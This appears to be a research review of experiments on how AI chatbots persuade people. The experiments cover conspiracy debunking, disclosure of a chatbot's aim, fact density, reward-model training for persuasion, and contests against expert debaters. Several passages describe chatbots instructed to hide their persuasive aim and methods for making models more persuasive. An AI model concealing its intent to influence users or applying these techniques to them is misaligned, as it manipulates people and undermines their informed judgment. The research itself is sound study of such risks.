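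The health study also gives some evidence about friendliness. *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* instructed the model not to praise participants, summarize their views or express understanding of why a theory appeals to people. The AI-labelled chatbot still had a moderate effect. No group talked with a friendlier version, so the study cannot show how much warmth would have added.

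Trust in AI seems to increase the effect somewhat. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 participants. Each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with an effect about 2 points larger. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still moved by 10.7 points.

Distrust can also make a chatbot seem less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants who received the stronger of two treatments rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 0.31 standard deviations lower.

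These results largely rule out the idea that debunking works only because people defer to a machine. They also complicate the simplest version of the evidence account, in which only the content matters. Listeners who cannot check a claim have to decide how far to trust its source, so they can reasonably find the same facts more persuasive when the speaker seems neutral.

### Disclosing the aim

*Just the Facts* tested the prediction that hidden influence weakens when it is disclosed. In one version, participants read before the conversation that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was not true. Belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

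Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a much larger loss. In their experiment, 1,500 British adults each talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policies, chosen because earlier experiments had found people relatively easy to persuade about them. Participants read that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence, to avoid emotional appeals, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly varied what people learned about it:

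- One group saw no notice, and its support for the policy rose by 12.6 points.
- The second group saw a card and a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI. Support rose by 13.1 points.
- The third group also read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide this aim. The card quoted the instructions, and the banner repeated the warning throughout the chat. Support rose by 6.3 points.

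The AI label made no difference because at least 98% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked with an AI. This finding bears on the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking with an AI. Disclosing the aim, by contrast, cut the shift in opinion roughly in half.

Chance could explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. In *Just the Facts*, the 95% interval for the effect of disclosure ran from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5. If disclosure had halved the standard fall, the loss would have been about 5.5 points, which is just inside that range. Only 132 people talked with the version whose aim was disclosed, compared with nearly 500 who read the full warning in the British study.

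The warnings also differed. The one in *Just the Facts* was a single sentence, and the same text then assured participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". The British card told people that a campaign's chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose, which is a good reason to distrust it. Because the card disclosed the chatbot's aim, method and concealment together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

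The topic may matter too. A person defending a conspiracy theory probably expects an AI to disagree, so a warning that the AI is one-sided adds little. A fact that contradicts the theory also keeps most of its persuasive force whoever supplies it. An argument for a policy depends more on which facts the speaker selects, so the same warning matters more.

After the full warning, people argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they did not become noticeably angrier. This fits the idea that they discounted a one-sided case. The result also gives some support to the hidden-influence account of manipulation, because about half of the usual shift depended on people not knowing the chatbot's instructions, even though it used factual arguments in every group. But the other half remained when people knew the instructions, and the chatbots in the election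 experiments persuaded people who knew their purpose from the start.

### When few facts are available

Conversations in which the chatbot has few facts to offer also test how much facts matter. Costello and colleagues measured how the model argued in the conversations about the shootings of Trump and Kirk. In the Trump conversations, where facts were scarcest, the share of the model's sentences that used logic, facts or evidence was 9.7 percentage points lower than in debunking conversations about older theories. Besides urging caution, the model more often asked open questions and advised people to rely on credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in those conversations the model argued much as it did about older theories.

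The conversations about the two shootings were almost equally persuasive. If having more facts available made the model more persuasive, the Kirk conversations should have had a clearly larger effect. But the two experiments also differed in date, model and participants, and the model chose its own strategy, so the comparison is weak evidence about what persuaded people.

Persuasion with few facts can still be rational. A lack of evidence for a plot is a reason to doubt it, and the researchers counted statements pointing this out as evidence-based reasoning. They also suggest that so soon after an event, believers have little evidence and may not yet hold their views firmly. The conversations did not increase trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting, perhaps because there was little official explanation to trust. An increase would have been more worrying, because people would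 have come to trust an explanation that barely existed.

A chatbot can also ask questions without supplying any counterevidence. The no-facts version in *Just the Facts* did not test this, because its instructions also banned critical thinking. *Replication of analyses retaining subjects who failed attention checks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) gives additional results for a "street epistemologist" chatbot, which was tested alongside reflection tasks. Street epistemology means asking someone how they reached a belief and how sure they are of it. Including less attentive participants did not materially change the results. The researchers measured each method's effect as the average fall in belief from before to after, and a simple measure like this can overstate persuasion. Still, someone who is asked for evidence and realizes they have very little has good reason to become less certain,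 even if the chatbot supplied no facts.

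## Why do chatbots that state more facts persuade more?

Chatbots lose much of their power to persuade when they are barred from using facts, at least about conspiracy theories and Canadian party leaders. This doesn't show that a chatbot which already uses facts would persuade more by adding others. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of making a chatbot more persuasive, in three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The methods that worked best also tended to make the chatbot state more fact-checkable claims, statements that someone could look up and find true or false. The number of these claims in a conversation is its information density.

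### How the experiments worked

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with UK adults recruited through Prolific, a paid survey site. Many people took part more than once, so the count of 76,977 participants represents 42,357 different people.

Each participant received a policy statement, for example that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. Before and after the conversation, participants said whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" scale and averaged the three answers.

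The computer also randomly chose which model each participant talked to, which persuasion strategy the model followed, whether it received personal data about the participant and, in the later experiments, whether it had extra training in persuasion. Comparing the strategies therefore shows the effect of each one's instructions as a whole. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, such as dogs or working from an office.

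Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the persuasive conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The average persuasive effect across all versions of the chatbot was 9.4 percentage points.

### Written messages and the effect after a month

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI instead of talking with it. GPT-4o's message had an effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation with it had an effect about 2.9 points larger. For GPT-4.5, the message had an effect of 6.9 points, and the conversation's effect was 3.6 points larger. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but their study was smaller and could more easily have missed a difference of this size. The comparison does not isolate the effect of interaction, because a conversation also takes longer and leaves room for more arguments.

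A month after the first experiment, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. In one set of conversations, the effect fell from 8.8 points to 3.2. The written message's effect fell from 6.1 points to 3.0, so the conversation had almost no advantage left. Each of the later estimates is uncertain by at least a point in either direction, but the conversation's effect shrank significantly more than the message's.

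These effects faded faster than those in the 2024 conspiracy experiments, where belief had not detectably recovered after two months. People who change their minds about a policy keep hearing arguments about it in the news, but few are likely to hear fresh evidence about a conspiracy theory they have given up. Fading is weak evidence that people never weighed the arguments, since people can forget even good arguments. The follow-up results combine all the persuasion strategies, so they don't show whether changes of opinion lasted longer after conversations full of facts.

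### Eight persuasion strategies

The researchers wrote eight sets of instructions, most of them based on research into how people persuade each other about politics. The table shows each strategy's average effect across the three experiments, relative to a basic prompt, and the average number of claims per conversation in the final experiment.

| Strategy | What the instructions asked for | Difference from basic prompt (pp) | Claims per conversation |
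|---|---|---|---|
| Information | New facts, data, studies and expert opinions | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Whichever of the other strategies seemed strongest | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Many arguments and rebuttals, as from a professional advocate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Signs that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Only to be as persuasive as possible | – | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Personal stories with emotional details | −0.02 | 6.9 |
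| Moral reframing | Arguments built on the listener's own moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Listening and asking questions first, then gentle challenges | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information prompt had a persuasive effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. Storytelling and norms did no better than giving the model no strategy, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse. This ranking contradicts a common view in political psychology that people resist facts that conflict with their group loyalties and respond better to appeals that suit their identity. It agrees with earlier experiments on human persuasion, in which new information moved people's opinions in its direction, largely regardless of their initial beliefs.

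We can learn less about exploitation from the ranking, because none of the instructions told the model to flatter, shame or frighten people. Someone who listens carefully, or who explains how a policy serves values the listener already holds, is usually offering reasons rather than manipulating. The debate prompt came closest to exploitation. Its long list of suggested devices included appeals to crisis, populism and national greatness, but also cost-benefit analysis and comparisons between countries. That prompt did fairly well, but we can't tell from the experiment which devices helped.

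The psychological strategies may also work better when a person uses them than when an AI does. Hackenburg and colleagues note that listeners may see an AI as less empathic, which would weaken deep canvassing in particular. The storytelling instructions required the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, and a listener may doubt that this person exists. In deep canvassing, the model also had to understand the participant's views before presenting any evidence, which takes up much of a seven-turn conversation.

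The researchers had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations for signs of each strategy to check that the models had followed their instructions. Each strategy scored highest in the conversations where the model had been told to use it. The researchers advise caution about these grades because no human raters confirmed them.

### Counting the claims

GPT-4o also counted the fact-checkable claims in the chatbots' messages, ignoring obvious statements and common knowledge. It found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages. It would count two claims in the invented message "Norway banned this in 2005, and deaths fell by a fifth", whether or not either was true.

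Two professional fact-checkers then counted the claims in 198 of the messages. Their average counts had a correlation of 0.87 with GPT-4o's, where 1 would mean the two sets of counts rose and fell exactly together. All the messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so this check is less informative about other models, some of which included far more claims per message.

Receptive people may lead a chatbot to state more facts, so the researchers compared the randomly assigned strategies instead of individual conversations. For each strategy, they averaged the number of claims and the final opinions. They did this separately for four sets of conversations, two from the first experiment and one from each of the other two, which gave 32 pairs of averages.

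Strategies with more claims generally persuaded people more. Each extra claim was associated with a persuasive effect 0.30 points larger (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. The interval is so wide because the analysis compares only eight strategies, even though tens of thousands of participants make each strategy's average precise.

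Each extra claim also seems to add less persuasion as the number of claims grows. In the larger set of conversations from the first experiment, the information prompt produced 6.4 more claims than the basic prompt and 2.7 more points of persuasion, or about 0.41 points per claim. In the final experiment, where the models wrote more, it produced 17.5 more claims but only 2.8 more points, or about 0.16 points per claim. In their 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the number of claims rather than the number itself. On that scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts the same as going from 10 to 20.

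Participants in the 2025 experiments also rated how far they agreed with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". Strategies with higher ratings were more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.90 and a narrower interval of 0.55 to 1.00. These ratings don't depend on counting claims correctly, but people gave them after the conversation, and those who had just changed their minds had a reason to say they had learned something. False claims could also leave people feeling well informed.

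### Training a chatbot to persuade

The results for strategies could reflect the researchers' own choices about how to write the eight prompts. A reward model provides a partly independent test, because it learns from past conversations and nobody tells it to prefer facts. Hackenburg and colleagues built and used theirs as follows:

1. They took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and cut each one into partial conversations: the first turn, the first two turns, and so on.
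2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. It also learned to predict the participant's next message and their later ratings of the conversation, which helped to stop it from simply memorizing the training examples.
3. In the later experiments, the reward model chose each of the chatbot's replies from at least 12 candidates.

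All the candidate replies followed the same strategy, so if the chatbot was told to tell stories, the reward model could select the most persuasive story but couldn't switch to statistics. The researchers think the chatbot would probably be even more persuasive if the reward model could also select between strategies.

The researchers tested the method on a small and a large version of Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download and modify. The reward model raised the average persuasive effect by 2.32 points, from 7.3, and the number of claims per conversation by 1.15. The small version's effect rose from 5.9 points to 9.0, which made it roughly as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

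Commercial models gained less from the reward model. In the final experiment, it raised their persuasive effect by 0.80 points and their number of claims by 0.32, an increase that just missed statistical significance. In the second experiment, it did not clearly change either. Commercial models may write candidate replies that are more alike, leaving the reward model less to choose from.

Claims and persuasion therefore rose together, but the extra claims are too few to explain most of the extra persuasion. At 0.30 points each, 1.15 more claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the increase for Llama. The reward model must have selected mainly for something else, such as clearer explanations, more relevant facts or a more agreeable tone.

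With the reward model, participants' agreement that they had learned a lot rose by 3.3 points. Across strategies, each additional point of agreement was associated with 0.40 points more persuasion, so this rise would account for about 1.3 of the 2.3 points of persuasion gained. The chatbot may have given more interesting or useful facts with the reward model, rather than simply more of them, but people who were persuaded for other reasons might also have given higher ratings.

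The researchers also tried a simpler method, training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. These models made 0.42 more claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive.

### Larger models and newer versions

Larger models were also more persuasive. The researchers measured size by the computation used in a model's initial training on text. Among models they had given the same conversational training, each tenfold increase in computation went with a 1.83-point increase in persuasive effect. The smallest model, a version of Qwen, moved people by 1.2 points, while the largest Llama model moved them by 8.7 in the same experiment.

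This pattern did not clearly hold among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. A tenfold increase in scale was associated with a rise of only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to +1.85. Companies also keep the sizes of many of these models secret, so the researchers had to use outside estimates.

Differences in post-training could matter more than size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers estimated that increasing computation a hundredfold beyond the largest models of the time would add only about 3.2 points.

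The March version also made many more claims than the August version. It averaged 27.8 per conversation against 10.9 with the information prompt, and 9.4 against 2.9 with the other seven prompts. This fits the idea that extra claims make a chatbot more persuasive, but OpenAI may have changed many other things about the model's writing between the two versions.

Newer chatbots do not necessarily make more claims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found 2.01 claims per message in their 2026 experiment, compared this with an average of 0.70 in the 2025 experiments, and suggested that their newer model was the most obvious reason for the difference. However, the 0.70 figure averages all eight strategies, whereas the 2026 chatbot was always told to use facts and evidence. Chatbots with the information prompt in the final 2025 experiment made about 3.4 claims per message, so the newer chatbot made fewer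 by this fairer comparison. The two studies also used separate procedures for finding claims.

### How much could the claims explain?

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how closely claims tracked persuasion across every combination of model, strategy, training and personal data. They used a two-stage regression, which makes one prediction and then uses it to make another:

1. A program predicted how many claims each combination would produce, based on its features. It made each prediction without using the conversations that it was predicting.
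2. A second calculation used the predicted number of claims, along with people's original opinions, to predict their opinions after the conversation.

The researchers compared the result with two other calculations, one that left out the claims and one that added a direct prediction of how persuasive each combination would be. The second set an upper limit on what the features could explain. The claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between combinations, and 75% among commercial models alone.

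The 44% figure describes why some versions of the chatbot were more persuasive than others, not how much of the average version's 9.4-point effect came from claims. It also includes the effects of anything that tends to accompany claims. For example, a more capable model may state more facts and also choose better arguments, and both would count towards the 44%.

The most persuasive combinations give a more concrete example. The researchers used another set of predictions to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, then measured the actual effect of those conversations. It was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. These 500 conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, compared with 5.6 overall. (The July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gave 22.1.) The slope of 0.30 then gives a rough prediction:

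- Extra claims: 22.5 − 5.6 = 16.9
- Predicted extra persuasion: 16.9 × 0.30 ≈ 5.1 points
- Actual extra persuasion: 15.9 − 9.4 = 6.5 points

The extra claims could therefore account for about 5 of the 6.5 points, but this estimate depends heavily on how much each claim adds. If each extra claim adds only 0.16 points, as the information prompt's results in the final experiment suggest, they account for about 2.7 points, or two-fifths of the gap. The lower value per claim may be more realistic for conversations that already contain so many facts.

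### Is the number of claims really the cause?

The experiments randomly assigned strategies, models and training, but not the number of claims. The information prompt changed much more than that number. It told the model to lead with the most compelling evidence, focus on facts the person probably didn't know, explain complicated points simply, correct misconceptions, cite studies and experts, and speak with authority. Any of these instructions could make a message more persuasive, and most would also increase the number of claims.

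Longer conversations cannot explain why some strategies persuaded more than others, because in the final experiment the deep canvassing chatbots sent the most messages and persuaded people least. Wordier messages also seem unlikely to be the main explanation. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) included both the number of words and the number of claims in one statistical model, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. Human persuaders who made more claims also tended to be more persuasive, so the pattern is not specific to how chatbots write.

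But the kind of claim does matter. In the final experiment, the mixed, debate and norms prompts each produced 12 or 13 claims per conversation. The mixed prompt was 1.9 points more persuasive than the basic prompt and the debate prompt was 1.2 points more persuasive, but the norms prompt was 0.9 points less persuasive. The 2.8-point gap between the mixed and norms prompts was as large as the information prompt's advantage over the basic prompt in that experiment.

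The norms prompt asked for figures on local support and endorsements from respected people. A claim that 60% of people favour a policy is as fact-checkable as a claim about the policy's cost, but it gives the listener less reason to think the policy is a good idea. If people were influenced only by the number of claims they heard, the three prompts should have worked about equally well. They did not, which favours the view that people respond to the content of the claims.

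Comparing models points the same way. The table shows results for the information prompt in the final experiment.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect (pp) | "I feel like I learned a lot" (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 15.5 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 27.8 | 15.4 | 80.3 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 11.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 72.5 |

Grok-3 made 13 more claims per conversation than GPT-4.5, but its persuasive effect was 3.7 points smaller. Its claims were also the least accurate among the four models, and some participants may have noticed. Others may have struggled to take in 35 claims in a few minutes. Participants felt they had learned less from Grok-3 than from GPT-4.5 or the newer GPT-4o, so how much they felt they had learned matched the persuasive effects better than the number of claims did.

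Earlier results also suggest that more claims don't always help. In *Just the Facts*, the short version of the debunking conversation stated fewer facts than the standard one and worked at least as well. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment averaged only about eight claims per conversation and still changed opinions substantially, although the conversations were about policies on which people were relatively easy to persuade.

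Chatbots that state more facts may persuade more because each claim is another chance to mention something the listener cares about and did not know. This explanation fits the results. If it is right, the first few claims would add the most, irrelevant ones would add little, and a model that chose its facts well could persuade more people than one that listed more. The number of claims would still predict persuasion, because a chatbot that says almost nothing specific has little chance of mentioning a fact that matters to the listener. The experiments cannot confirm this explanation because they did not record which claims changed people's minds.

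A count of claims also can't separate real evidence from false claims that look like evidence, because it includes both. To find out whether the number of claims itself matters, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the model, its instructions and its choice of facts the same. The 2026 study of expert persuaders came closer to this by limiting how fast the AI could write.

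## Why does AI now out-persuade skilled people?

Early comparisons gave little evidence that language models persuade better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI was more persuasive than humans by a negligible 0.02 standard deviations on average (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang) had already found AI and humans about equally persuasive across 121 experiments, with AI in roles such as virtual assistant and robot journalist.

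The seven studies behind the average differ greatly. They yielded 12 comparisons, of which five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues analyzed model, format and subject together, AI's performance relative to humans was about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages. They acknowledge that 12 comparisons are too few for an analysis with so many factors, but the result agrees with the advantage for conversation in the 2025 political experiments.

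*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) contributed nearly half of the participants and found no significant difference between a chatbot and campaign advertising. Newer models did better in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), where chatbots from four companies raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words, so this doesn't show that AI would beat a person given the same time.

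### Paid persuaders in a quiz

One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), did compare a chatbot with human persuaders in live conversation. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two possible answers each and earned money for correct ones. Most of them chatted about each question with either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A computer randomly assigned this partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

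When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. Claude's lead was 10.3 percentage points when the persuaders argued for wrong answers, but only 3.5 when they argued for right ones. People who took the quiz alone got about 70% right, which left less room to push them towards right answers.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and the humans wrote 14. Claude also used more words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "definitely". Liu and colleagues concluded from a mediation analysis that Claude's advantage may come partly from its extremely confident claims.

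Emphatic language appears to explain a fairly small part of Claude's lead. Of the roughly 8 points, maximizers (words such as "completely") accounted for an estimated 1.4 and the number of words for 4.8. The estimate for maximizers was statistically significant, but the one for length was too imprecise to be significant (95% interval −1.4 to 10.9). The analysis also ignored context, so it would count "not completely true" as emphatic. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers even more often than Claude but had no significant overall lead over the human persuaders.

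Claude's lead also shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points on the first question and fell by roughly one point per question, mainly because of questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently resisted Claude's argument for a wrong answer, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. This suggests that people were judging Claude's reliability as they went, although they did not lose trust in human persuaders in the same way.

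### Tournament winners, champion debaters and canvassers

For their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited human opponents for the AI who were much more skilled than quiz participants who write 14 words, and gave them time to prepare. In three experiments, Prolific participants held text conversations about one of ten UK policies, such as abolishing the two-child benefit cap or returning historic objects to other countries. (A fourth experiment measured donations to charity.) Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers instructed all the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to focus on information.

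The researchers selected the best amateurs through a four-round tournament of 1,154 people, with roughly the top tenth advancing to the main experiment. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

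| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Most of these leads are measured against the AI's average across the three experiments, but the figure for coached debaters uses only the AI conversations from their own experiment. Measured that way, the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points rather than 4.6.

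Skill and preparation clearly helped, since the debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as random laypeople, but no individual reliably beat the AI. The most persuasive person in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's average. Because estimates for individuals are uncertain, this one was pulled towards the group average to allow for luck. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16.

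The AI's lead was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). People who know little have more to learn from the AI's factual claims, but they are also less able to tell whether those claims are true.

### Slowing the AI down

The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to improve the humans' performance and restrict the AI.

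Forty-three of the human debaters used a purpose-built coaching tool in two four-hour sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

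The restricted AI waited an average of about 92 seconds before replying and had a target of 51 words per message. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers changed the requested length each day to correct for earlier overshooting or undershooting:

requested length = (51 − share of data collected × average length so far) ÷ (1 − share of data collected)

For example, if the model's replies had averaged 61 words halfway through data collection, the next request would be for (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5 = 41 words, which would bring the final average to 51.

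With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is more persuasive because it has better insight into human psychology. The restricted AI used the same underlying models and the same basic strategy. If its advantage had come from detecting what a person wanted to hear, some of that advantage should have remained when its messages were shorter, but none did.

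Participants' ratings of their partner also suggest that information mattered most. The limits lowered ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much people had learned by 11.8 points each on a 100-point scale. They lowered ratings of feeling understood by 6.8 points and of enjoyment by 6.4. People gave these ratings after the conversation, so those the AI had failed to persuade may have rated it lower on everything.

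### What the lost claims cost

The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary one. If the lost claims caused the whole difference, we can work out roughly what they were worth:

- Going from 37 claims to 12 means dividing by about 3.1, which is the same as halving the number about 1.6 times.
- Each halving therefore cost 4.2 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2.6 points.
- The 2025 slope of 0.30 points per claim would instead predict a loss of 25 × 0.30 = 7.5 points.

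The loss was a little over half of what the straight line predicts, which fits the diminishing returns in the 2025 experiments. At a loss of 2.6 points per halving, removing the first 18 or so of the 37 claims loses about 0.14 points per claim, and removing the next nine loses about 0.28 points per claim. The average over all 25 lost claims is 0.17 points, almost the same as for the information prompt in the last of the 2025 experiments.

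Groups of persuaders that made more claims were also more persuasive. In the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups, and the pattern held among the humans alone. This evidence isn't decisive, because there were only four human groups, and those that made more claims had also prepared more and were more skilled.

The coached debaters don't fit the claim-counting explanation well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to 4.6. The restricted AI made 12. If each halving of the number of claims lowers persuasion by 2.6 points, the debaters should have been about 3.6 points less persuasive than the restricted AI, but the two tied.

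Perhaps the debaters chose better facts or explained them better. Or the limits may have made the AI less persuasive in ways unrelated to claims, in which case losing each claim mattered less than the calculation suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared humans and AI while statistically holding the number of claims constant. The AI then had no significant lead, and when they included the restricted AI, humans were 1.4 points ahead (95% interval −0.1 to 3.0). The number of claims can therefore statistically account for the AI's lead over humans, but a human's claim may be more persuasive than an AI's.

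### What else the limits changed

The restricted AI wrote shorter messages as well as making fewer claims. A 51-word message has less room to explain why a fact matters, answer an objection or acknowledge what the other person said. The experiment did not include an AI that wrote long messages with few claims, so it can't separate the value of facts from the value of explaining them.

The minute-and-a-half wait for each reply also gave people time to come up with counterarguments or notice a weak point. The difference in thinking time is smaller than it looks, because a 294-word message takes over a minute to read, but reading leaves less attention for objections than waiting does. If the extra time reduced persuasion, that would support the idea that people respond to material they cannot check as it arrives. Testing slow replies with no length limit, and short replies with no delay, would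 show which restriction mattered.

The interface slowed the human persuaders too. They could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply, so a debater with eight hours of research had to write out every fact during the conversation. The researchers needed these rules to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a campaigner with prepared answers could work much faster. The researchers also caution that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. Linch (2026) likewise argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AI's lead over professionals probably does not yet hold outside the laboratory.

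### Emphasis, arguing back and the information prompt

Hackenburg and colleagues found that emphatic language did not explain the AI's lead in their experiments. Together with the DeepSeek result, this makes confident wording an unlikely general explanation. It may still have helped Claude in the quiz, where people had only a short exchange on each question and little other information.

People may also behave differently towards a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person while others knew it was an AI. Those who knew argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI has no real opinions or that its position is fixed, which would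 make arguing with it pointless.

Tomaino's explanation might account for part of the effect of slowing the AI down. Participants rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like than the ordinary one, so they may have argued back more. However, in the earlier experiments on conspiracy beliefs, labelling the partner as an AI either had no effect or was a disadvantage, so the direction of the effect is not consistent. The explanation also does not explain why the human groups that stated more facts were more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask participants whether they thought their partner was an AI, because the question could have affected later conversations.

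Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments are the most direct challenge to the information explanation. They compared a plain instruction to persuade with the information prompt from the 2025 political experiments, and found no overall advantage for the information prompt. In the second experiment, the information prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. The older GPT-4.1 had also been less persuasive with the information prompt in the first experiment.

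Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. The use of sources, evidence and numbers had no detectable relationship with opinion change, while urging people to take action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest positive relationship. These associations are weak evidence of causation, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already agrees with it. The rating model scored how prominent evidence was on a five-point scale and did not count the chatbot's claims.

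The GPT results are harder to dismiss because the researchers assigned the prompts at random. They show that telling a model to emphasize information can displace something that works better. The plain prompt still allowed facts, so the results don't mean that GPT models persuade without them. The contests with experts gave every AI an information-based strategy, so they can't show whether some of the models would have beaten the debaters by more with another approach.

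### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants back to give their opinions again. Typically, ten months had passed since the first two experiments and five since the one with canvassers. The AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also shrunk substantially. The AI's lead could by then be no more than about 2 points, unless people had turned against the positions the humans argued for.

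The effects in the 2025 experiments shrank by more than half after one month, so a further decline over five to ten months is not surprising. As in those experiments, the fading is weak evidence about whether people weighed the AI's claims or only took the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

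## Does personal data give a chatbot leverage over the individual?

In the debunking conversations, the chatbot tailored its replies to the reasons people gave. Such tailoring gives a chatbot little psychological leverage, because people choose which reasons to mention and can judge whether the reply addresses them. Personalization, which uses facts about the person, could give it more, because those facts may have nothing to do with the subject. If they reveal a person's weaknesses, the chatbot could gain leverage that the person doesn't know about. If such leverage accounts for much of a chatbot's persuasiveness, personal data should make it far more persuasive.

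### Debating GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested personal data in 600 online debates with 900 American adults. The debates covered 30 questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and followed a fixed format:

1. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5.
2. They learned which side to argue, which a computer had chosen at random regardless of their own views, and had four minutes to write an opening argument.
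3. They had three minutes to answer their opponent's arguments and another three to write a conclusion.
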